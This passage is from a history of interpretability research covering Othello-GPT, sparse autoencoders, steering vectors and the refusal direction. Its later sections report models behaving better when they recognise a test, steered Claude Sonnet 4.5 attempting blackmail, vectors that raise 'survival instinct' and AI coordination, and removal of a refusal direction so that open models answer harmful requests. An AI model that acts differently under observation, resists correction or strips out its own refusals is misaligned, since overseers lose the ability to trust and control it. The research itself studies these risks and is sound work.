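The effects are clearly specific to the pattern, but the model usually still gave the move a reasonable probability, and its overall accuracy stayed above 99%. Singh and colleagues concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. Four questions may also be too few for a long line of discs, so some of the unexplained neurons could simply follow longer rules.

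The main evidence against the view that the model uses only local rules comes from a 2025 analysis by Maar. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar identified "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and work over the whole board. This evidence is limited because a model could have both local rules and whole-board circuits, as the MATS group had allowed.

The MATS group had suggested studying the model's mistakes as another way to investigate the question. According to *How High Is 0.6?*, the model's top guess is legal 99.94% of the time overall but 98.67% of the time after a pass, which the input does not mark. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves, which rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Both results fit rules that handle common situations better than rare ones. They would also fit a general procedure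 that eight layers can't complete on a crowded board.

It is unproven that Othello-GPT follows one coherent procedure, and the model does not always finish building the board before choosing moves. It mostly builds the board in its first five layers and uses it in the next two. Each stage involves many local rules, and nobody has fully explained some of the mechanisms.

### Later uses and chess

The release of the model's weights made much of this work possible, and researchers and teachers still use the model. Tapken presented both the original paper and the linear result in a Heidelberg University seminar on interpretability in 2024. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses Othello-GPT as the best-known evidence that language models can form world models, and explains why the first probes left room for doubt. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses it as a case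 study of what it means for a machine to understand something. Researchers also use Othello to test sparse autoencoders, because they know in advance which features the model should have.

*MetaOthello* (2026) turns Othello into a family of games for studying several world models within transformers. Each game has a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how each move changes the board. Researchers can change one part and keep the others, for example by changing which discs flip but not the rule for legal moves.

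Nanda cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about language models from these results. Othello-GPT only has to predict legal moves, so an internal board is extremely useful to it, and two numbers per square would take up about a quarter of its residual stream. A language model has many other things to predict and may find shortcuts that take less space. He expected language models to build such representations sometimes, when the gain is worth the space.

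Chess is closer to that situation because its records are common in ordinary text. In 2021 Toshniwal and others trained a language model on chess moves and inferred from its predictions that it was tracking the board, without examining its internals. Karvonen's 2024 paper on chess-playing language models did examine the internals, and Cao and colleagues cite it among the studies in which linear probes recovered the board. This extends the linear result to another game. It is weaker evidence about how a model could calculate something as complicated as captures in Othello, because chess pieces never change colour and, as Nanda noted, a model could find a piece by looking up its most recent move.

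In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a different kind of chess model, Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Five of the six authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and one was independent. Leela receives the board directly and plays to win, so the researchers did not need to test whether it represents the position. They asked whether it looks ahead or relies only on simple heuristics. They found that it represents the best future moves, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

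## Sparse autoencoders outside and inside the laboratories, 2022 to 2023

Researchers can work out from Othello's rules which features to look for, but they have no such list for a language model. Its neurons are a poor substitute because many are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small Anthropic model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain why a single neuron responds to such different inputs.

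A sparse autoencoder is trained to find a model's feature directions without labels. In late 2022, researchers at a small company showed that a simple version worked on artificial data. Volunteers and fellows then applied the method to language models in public, while a team at Anthropic also worked on it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. This one takes an activation vector x, converts it into a longer list of numbers f, called latents, and rebuilds the vector from them. In Anthropic's version:

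f = ReLU(W_e (x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the latents)

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the vector by a matrix W_e, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero. The offsets b_e determine how strong a signal must be before a latent switches on. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant vector b. The first part of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second part, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active latent, and λ sets its weight. Without the fixed length, training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the latents smaller.

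For example, take the three overlapping features from the superposition example, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let the encoder and the decoder both use these directions, with b and b_e at zero. If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder's products are 2, −1 and −1, the ReLU leaves (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). The table compares this with other possible latents for the same vector, with λ = 0.1:

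| Latents | Rebuilt vector | Reconstruction loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (3, 1, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1.95, 0, 0) | (1.95, 0) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The three directions add up to zero, so (3, 1, 1) also rebuilds the vector perfectly, and only the penalty favours the one-feature reading. The penalty also biases the latent downwards. The total loss is lowest at 1.95, slightly below the true strength, and later architectures were designed to remove this bias. Features can also interfere with each other. If the first two were both present at strength 1, this encoder would give 0.5 for each, and the rebuilt vector would be half as long as it should be.

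### Sparse coding and the interim report

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders goes back at least to the 1990s, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed sparse coding as a model of the visual cortex. Researchers later applied related methods to word embeddings. In March 2021 Yun and others, including Olshausen and Yann LeCun, used dictionary learning on the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Bricken and colleagues describe the result as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer features than dimensions. In September 2022 Anthropic's "Toy Models of Superposition" suggested dealing with superposition by using dictionary learning, by building models without superposition, or by combining the two.

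Sharkey, Braun and Millidge responded to that paper in mid-December 2022 with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, so the report came from an institution, though not a frontier laboratory.

They generated artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. They trained sparse autoencoders on this data and compared each true direction with the closest learned one. The autoencoders recovered the true directions almost completely, for sparsity penalties across nearly a tenfold range and for dictionaries from one to eight times the necessary size. This surprised them, because an autoencoder could in principle have rebuilt the data well using the wrong directions.

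Their results on a real language model were inconclusive. They trained a six-layer transformer and applied the method to its MLPs, but the plots did not resemble those from the artificial data, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. They also gave a heavily qualified estimate of over 100,000 features for a 256-dimensional residual stream. Sharkey later regretted publishing that figure because many people had read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough.

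### The public replications of 2023

On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of Conjecture released *Minor sparse coding update*, a short set of slides on work they had done mainly in January and February. They had switched to a tiny language model with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and this time the results looked much more like those from the artificial data.

Conjecture's code was proprietary. On 2 June Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, posted a replication of the artificial-data experiments with open code. By then Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated them. On 16 June Cunningham and Riggs reported that they had reproduced the core results on small transformers, this time with a stream of 32 numbers. A post of 5 July tentatively reported more than 600 features with a single recognisable meaning in a small language model. A post of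 17 July reported that sparse autoencoders scored higher than alternative methods under automated scoring.

The replications also improved the training method. The interim report had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which made good settings harder to find as dictionaries grew. Sharkey recalls that Riggs noticed the problem.

### The September 2023 paper

This work led to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Riggs were affiliated with EleutherAI, and Cunningham was also in MATS. Robert Huben listed no affiliation. Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the project. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy supported Riggs and Huben. The paper counts as independent work with institutional support. The peer-reviewed version (Huben, Cunningham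 and colleagues, 2024) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

The team studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. They used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, which halves the memory needed. A training run on 5 to 50 million activations took under an hour on a single GPU, so other researchers outside the laboratories could afford to repeat it.

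They measured interpretability with a method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a latent and wrote a description of the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five latents in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so the descriptions varied widely in quality.

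The average score matters more, and in the early layers the method's latents averaged much higher than the individual entries of the stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the method barely improved on the alternatives. Dictionaries smaller than the stream also scored well, so a high score alone doesn't show that a model has more features than dimensions.

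For a causal test, Cunningham and colleagues returned to the indirect object task, in which a model has to say who received an object. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence with one name changed and stored the latents. Then they ran the original sentence and moved the stream towards the stored values, one chosen set of latents at a time:

x_new = x + sum over chosen latents of (stored value − current value) × direction

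They ranked the latents with ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding algorithm. Patching latents brought the model's predictions closer to those for the altered sentence with fewer and smaller changes than patching principal components did. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty didn't have this advantage. The test used 50 sentences on one task. The sparser dictionaries never got as close to the target because they lost more information.

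That loss was substantial. Replacing the stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The method also worked less well on MLPs, where many latents never activated.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. They had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to fire at once, but concluded that this wouldn't give neurons that each had a single meaning.

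Their explanation uses a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that context but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens in the others, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two contexts, even without superposition.

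So they turned to sparse autoencoders, which they trained on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. That was at least 160 times as many activations as the outside team used. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096.

Their best example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data, but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The most similar neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also found an almost identical latent in a second transformer, which they trained from a different random start. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with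 0.46 for neurons.

These examples were hand-picked, so one of the researchers also scored a random sample without knowing which items were latents and which were neurons. The median latent scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The sample contained only 162 latents and neurons, and the scorer was a member of the team. An automated test supported the result. Given a description of a latent, Claude was 74% accurate at identifying which tokens the latent made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

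A sparse autoencoder could also find patterns that exist only in the text, not in the model. To check, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another autoencoder on its activations. This autoencoder mostly found latents for single tokens, and the researchers couldn't interpret most of the others. The trained model therefore contributes structure that the text alone doesn't.

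Bricken and colleagues also found that features split as the dictionary grows. With 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing data as text. With 4,096, base64 was split among three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text. They suggested that small dictionaries summarise the finer features of large ones. The splitting could also mean there is no single correct list of features. Cunningham and colleagues had seen a hint of this too, since no point stood out as the right one in their smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy.

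The two papers complement each other:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | One-layer transformer built for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | MLP |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 5 to 50 million activations | 8 billion activations |
| Number of latents | 0.5 to 8 times the stream's width | 1 to 256 times the number of neurons |
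| Evidence for interpretability | Automated scores against four alternatives | Blind human scores, automated scores and four detailed case studies, compared with neurons |
| Causal tests | Patching on the indirect object task, removing latents | Removing latents, fixing them at a high value while the model writes |
| Loss from using the reconstruction | Perplexity rises from 25 to 40 at one layer | 21% of the MLP's benefit to predictions disappears |

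The figures in the last row aren't comparable, because the teams replaced different parts of different models. Anthropic's paper has better evidence about individual latents, including their effects on the output, while the outside paper has better evidence that the method works in models with several layers. Bricken and colleagues cited such work as a reason to expect their own results to generalise.

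Anthropic also invited outside comments and published them with the paper. Neel Nanda, whom it described as an external researcher, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to replicate. He released two trained autoencoders and a tutorial. However, more than half of his latents fired very rarely, and almost all of these detected the same direction, which he couldn't interpret. He also found that a latent's encoder and decoder directions were only moderately similar, which argues against using one matrix for both, as Bricken and colleagues had already concluded.

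### Who was first

Anthropic's paper describes the interim reports as having "independently investigated the sparse autoencoder approach" in response to the toy-models paper, and calls the project by Cunningham and colleagues a "parallel investigation". It credits the Conjecture team for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. It also acknowledges each of the later replications by Cunningham, Riggs and Huben.

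The two groups worked in parallel but were in contact throughout. Bricken had commented on the interim report in 2022, and Adam Jermyn, another core contributor at Anthropic, gave feedback on the September paper. Anthropic thanked Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs and Huben for comments on its own paper.

*Mechanistic Interpretability*, an undated set of community slides, puts it more bluntly: "Anthropic wasn't first, HAL did it before them". HAL appears to stand for Hoagy, Aidan and Logan. They did publish a few weeks before Anthropic, but the claim leaves out most of the history. Dictionary learning on transformers dates from at least 2021, and Anthropic had proposed it as a remedy for superposition. Conjecture then showed that a simple autoencoder could recover superposed features in artificial data. The independent researchers' own contribution was to make the method public and reproducible and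 to show that it gave interpretable latents in real language models.

Sharkey thought the interim report had probably sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. That is one participant's guess, but it fits the evidence, since Anthropic was already working on the problem and would probably have reached the method anyway.

### The first large models

The interim report already warned that extracting features from the largest models might cost more than training those models. Bricken and colleagues noted that a dictionary 100 times as large as an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons needs about 20 billion parameters. They concluded that much of the field's agenda now depended on a difficult engineering problem, and that frontier laboratories were well equipped to solve it.

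The laboratories took the lead in 2024. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May, extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and OpenAI released *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* the same year. The citation of Anthropic's paper in *SplInterp* (2025) lists an H. Cunningham, so the lead author of the outside paper had apparently joined Anthropic's effort.

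Barez and colleagues date feature extraction from models with billions of parameters to mid-2024 and cite both Cunningham's paper and Anthropic's. Only Anthropic's reached that scale; the larger model in Cunningham's paper had 410 million parameters. The outside researchers lacked the computing power to work at that scale and had no access to the weights of a model like Claude 3 Sonnet. They could study open models, where anyone could check their results, and they later worked on the method's design and exposed some of its failures.

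## Steering vectors, 2023 to 2026

Steering a model with a vector takes very little computing power, unlike training sparse autoencoders on large models. In May 2023 a group of mostly outsiders published a forum post showing a simple way to steer GPT-2-XL, and later expanded it into a paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). They list a single workstation graphics card with 24 GB of memory as their hardware, and TransformerLens among their software. Alexander Turner, the first author, found several of their striking examples within an hour of first trying the technique.

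Turner and David Udell were independent researchers, and Ulisse Mini was at MATS. The other authors worked at a non-profit, a university, a small research firm and Anthropic. Monte MacDiarmid, the Anthropic author, wrote most of the main library code. The paper counts as independent work with one laboratory co-author.

### Adding the difference between two prompts

The method, activation addition, has four steps:

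1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad them to the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each and store the residual stream entering one layer.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and multiply the result by a coefficient c.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled difference to the stream at the first tokens, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.

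In symbols, with h for the stream entering the chosen layer,

h_new = h + c × (h_love − h_hate)

Suppose the stream had two entries, and "Love" gave (3, 1) and "Hate" gave (−1, 2). The difference is (4, −1). With c = 2, adding (8, −2) changes the stream for a user's prompt from (1, 5) to (9, 3), and the model continues from there.

Unmodified GPT-2-XL continued the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues tried various prompt pairs until they found ones that worked and chose the best of three attempts for each example, so the examples show that steering can work, but not how often it does. They also listed vectors that failed.

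A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, added at the best layer, led GPT-2-XL to write about weddings in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to general-knowledge questions.

In another test, a model had to continue a film review with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised the success rate of Meta's OPT model from 17.5% to 43.2% for positive reviews and from 44.5% to 56.4% for negative ones. The text also became less fluent, as its perplexity, measured with another model, rose from about 9 to between 21 and 24. An older method called FUDGE succeeded 53.2% of the time for positive reviews at a similar perplexity.

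The effect on toxic language was smaller. Steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3.

### Earlier and concurrent work

Adding and subtracting vectors to change meaning was an old idea in language research. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect steering vectors to the word analogies that word2vec popularized in 2013, which used arithmetic on word vectors to capture relations between words.

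The closest predecessor was *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), from the Allen Institute for AI and Arrive Bio. The researchers used gradient descent to find a vector that made a small GPT-2 model write a target sentence. Adding the vector in the middle layers reproduced sentences almost perfectly. They also took the difference between the average vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative reviews and used it to change the sentiment of other sentences. With a large enough multiplier, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty".

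That is already a difference between averages. However, Subramani and colleagues had to run an optimisation for every sentence before averaging, whereas activation addition uses activations the model produces anyway.

In June 2023 a Harvard group, led by Kenneth Li of the original Othello-GPT paper and Oam Patel, published *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They trained a linear probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones, then chose the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. While the model writes, they shift the output of each chosen head:

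output_new = output + α × σ × θ

Here θ is the head's direction from false to true answers, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer. For the open model Alpaca, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

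The group also compared ways of choosing θ, using the LLaMA 7B model:

| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5% |
| Random direction | 31.2% |
| Weights of the probe | 34.8% |
| Difference between the averages for true and false answers | 42.3% |

The difference between averages changed the model's behaviour better than the direction that best separates true from false answers, and this difference became the basis of the later independent method. In a separate comparison in which each method could use only 5% of the questions, prompting the model with worked examples scored 49.5%, the intervention scored 43.5%, and the two together scored 51.4%.

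The term "representation engineering" comes from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023), a paper by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and several universities. They proposed studying how a whole layer represents concepts such as honesty, instead of working up from neurons and circuits. They usually found a concept's direction by running principal component analysis on the differences between paired activations. They used the directions to read a model's state and to change it by adding a direction, removing the activations' component along it, or strengthening whatever component was already there. Later work on refusal made removal well known.

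Zou and colleagues also pointed out a weakness of fixed vectors, which push the model the same way whatever the input. Their alternative runs each input through the model with two contrasting prompts and uses the difference in activations as the steering vector for that input only. They found this much stronger, but it requires extra computation for every input, so they also trained small additions to the model's weights to imitate the effect.

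| Method | How researchers obtain the vector | Where they add it |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | Optimisation for each sentence | Various layers, at the first token or all of them |
| Activation addition, 2023 | Difference between two prompts | One layer, at the first tokens of the user's prompt |
| Inference-time intervention, 2023 | Difference between averages for true and false answers | 48 attention heads, at every new token |
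| Representation engineering, 2023 | Main component of many paired differences, or a new difference for each input | Several layers |

Li and colleagues cited the activation addition post as earlier work, and Turner and colleagues credited Li's group at Harvard with developing a similar method independently. Zou and colleagues cited posts by both Turner and Nina Panickssery, a MATS scholar then publishing as Nina Rimsky. The independent group, which had not invented steering, contributed evidence that two short prompts and no training were enough, in a form that anyone with a mid-sized open model could try.

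### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery turned her posts into the paper from her MATS fellowship, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Turner was a co-author. By the time the paper appeared, Panickssery and two other co-authors, her mentor Evan Hubinger and Meg Tong, were at Anthropic.

A vector from a single pair of prompts also contains whatever else happens to differ between them. The new method averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by either the answer letter that shows the behaviour or the letter that shows its opposite:

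v = average over all questions of (activation at the letter showing the behaviour − activation at the other letter)

x_new = x + α × v

The researchers take the activations at one layer and add the vector at that same layer, for every token after the user's prompt. Suppose the first entry of the residual stream represents the behaviour and the second represents whether the answer letter was A or B. A question where A shows the behaviour might give a difference of (3, 5), and one where B shows it might give (3, −5). Averaging the two gives (3, 0), which keeps the behaviour and removes the letter.

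Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Corrigibility here means accepting changes to oneself, and myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to make the vectors. The positive prompt is a system prompt (a standing instruction) that tells the model to show the behaviour.

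| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No change | Vector added | Positive prompt only | Positive prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
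| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Steering changed six of the seven behaviours in the intended direction, both when the researchers added the vector and when they subtracted it, but sycophancy fell in both cases. This doesn't fit their statement that the method steered every behaviour consistently on such questions, though they took these measurements at layer 13 and the best layer for this model was usually 14 or 15.

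The vector alone beat the positive prompt alone on four behaviours and did worse on three. The two combined beat the prompt alone on five. The authors acknowledge that a better prompt might have done more.

They also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from the smaller model, nominally from 1 to 10, although some averages were below 1. Adding the vector raised the score for myopic reward from 1.65 to 4.38 and for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70, but did not change refusal, which stayed at 4.62. Fine-tuning the model on the same questions had a larger effect than steering on five of the seven behaviours, including survival instinct, where fine-tuning reached 8.86 and steering 5.66. Steering did better on myopic reward and on sycophancy, where fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.58 to 0 instead of raising it. The researchers had not tuned the fine-tuning settings, so a more careful comparison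 would probably favour fine-tuning further.

The researchers claimed too confidently that steering does little damage. They tested general knowledge with questions from the MMLU benchmark, cut down to two options each. The unmodified model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63. Most vectors changed this by a few hundredths, but subtracting the hallucination vector lowered it to 0.57, which removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing (0.50). Larger multipliers also made the text visibly worse, which limited how strongly the researchers could steer.

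Vectors made from the base Llama 2 model also steered the chat model, most strongly at layers 10 to 15. Chat training had apparently left the model's representations of these behaviours largely intact.

The paper appeared at a main conference in computational linguistics in 2024, and other researchers reused its method. For example, *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies the same procedure to refusal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

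### Steering against test awareness

The most prominent laboratory use of steering vectors is in safety tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic investigated it with tools from mechanistic interpretability. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, was the company's first system card to use such tools. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the researchers found that internal features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. These features were active when the model read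 a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

The researchers then suppressed the model's representation of being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes two kinds of vector. Some came from sparse autoencoder latents related to evaluations, and others from contrasting pairs of statements, such as one that the following scenario is fiction and one that it is real. The second kind is built the same way as the vectors in activation addition.

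After steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it gave more misaligned responses. By one informal account, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from zero to roughly 8%. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2026 J-space experiment, removing words such as "fake" from the same model's J-space led to some blackmail attempts.

Neither result proves that the steered model behaves as it would in real use. A vector for "this is real" may also change how the model handles threats or moral questions, and strong steering with any vector can damage the model. A random vector of the same size is the natural control, and Li and colleagues had shown its value with their truthfulness scores. If random vectors raise misalignment as much as the chosen ones, the change reflects damage and provides little evidence about test awareness.

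Steering has a practical advantage over prompting here because it leaves the text unchanged, whereas an instruction to treat a scenario as real may make the model more suspicious. Hua was working on a related MATS project that used models deliberately trained to behave differently in evaluations. With such models, researchers can check whether steering recovers the behaviour they trained in.

In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model talks significantly more often about being evaluated than earlier models did, and that its internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The company has so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

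Anthropic uses the general method that Turner's group and Panickssery developed publicly. MacDiarmid, Hubinger, Tong and Panickssery each worked on at least one of those papers and have also worked at Anthropic, so the papers probably influenced the company directly. Anthropic's work on persona vectors, which came out of a fellowship, extended steering to character traits.

### Uneven effects and side effects

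Contrastive activation addition adds the same vector to every input, regardless of how strongly the model already shows the behaviour. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation. Suppose two prompts have readings of 1 and 5 along the vector, and the model shows the behaviour when the reading exceeds 6. Adding 4 raises the readings to 5 and 9, which changes the model's behaviour on the second prompt but not on the first.

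Averages over 50 questions hide differences between inputs. Tan and others (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on individual inputs. It varied widely, and on some inputs the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. Part of the variation came from biases unrelated to the behaviour, such as the model's preference for one answer letter. Vectors often still worked on reworded prompts, but for several behaviours they did not.

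AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compared steering with its main alternatives on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Prompting controlled the models best, followed by fine-tuning. Differences between averages were among the best methods for detecting concepts in text but were much less effective for steering, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. The ranking for control agrees with the Harvard group's result for worked examples. It is less favourable to steering than Panickssery's comparison with system prompts, which covered seven behaviours and a small number of prompts.

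These results narrow the original claims. People other than the method's inventors have confirmed that a vector from contrasting prompts changes a model's average behaviour. However, it does not reliably control a particular answer, and for ordinary purposes a good prompt usually works better. Steering is more useful when researchers want to change something inside the model without changing the text it reads, as in the tests on Sonnet 4.5.

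Researchers are still proposing new steering methods in 2026. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) is one of several papers that adjust the intervention to each input, which addresses the weakness Zou and colleagues described in 2023. It cites contrastive activation addition, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) cites activation addition. Researchers also now study the side effects of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) offers a suite of tests for the damage that steering methods do. Among other work, it cites a benchmark of how steering affects several aspects of safety and a study of the trade-off between changing a model's behaviour and preserving its capabilities.

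## The refusal direction, 2024 to 2026

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and this behavior had been hard to change with steering vectors. Panickssery's vector changed how Llama 2 answered multiple-choice questions about refusal, but not what it wrote in free-form text. Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso worked on the problem in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, with Panickssery as their mentor, and Arditi then continued in MATS under Neel Nanda. Their paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), became one of the best-known to come out of any fellowship.

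Arditi was independent, and his co-authors included students and researchers at ETH Zürich, the University of Maryland and MIT. Panickssery had moved to Anthropic by then, and Nanda was at Google DeepMind. The Long-Term Future Fund and AI Safety Support, another charity, funded the work. The paper counts as independent work with supervisors from two laboratories. Arditi and colleagues presented it in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

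### From a circuit to a direction

Arditi and Obeso originally planned to find the refusal circuit. They used activation patching, path patching and attribution patching to look for the heads and neurons that mattered most. They found that patching six attention heads at a single token was enough to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model refuse. This gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight into how refusal worked.

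They later suggested that looking for a dedicated refusal circuit may have been a mistake, because models learn to refuse during fine-tuning, and some research suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits. Nanda recalls that the eventual result came from a fallback idea Arditi had while using his partial results to get a model to stop refusing.

The new hypothesis was that many different harmful requests all produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses whenever this feature is present. To find it, the group ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and compared the average activations:

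r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

As in Panickssery's method, averaging cancels properties that vary in the same way in both sets, such as the length of the requests.

The group measured activations between the end of the request and the start of the model's answer. They then used a small set of other requests to choose one vector for each model.

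### Tests on thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. If the direction is necessary for refusal, removing it should make a model answer requests it normally refuses, and if it is sufficient, adding it should make a model refuse requests it normally answers.

To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers removed it from the models' activations while the models responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They checked each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier, to judge whether it was harmful. They needed both checks because a broken model might write gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases but doesn't answer the request. The unmodified models refused nearly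 everything. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply and many answers were harmful.

To test sufficiency, they added the vector while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the group first announced the result, they called this half unsurprising because earlier work had already induced refusals.

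Removing the direction did little damage to general performance. In Llama 3 70B, accuracy fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was the only benchmark where scores fell consistently across models. Llama 3 70B's score dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Some TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

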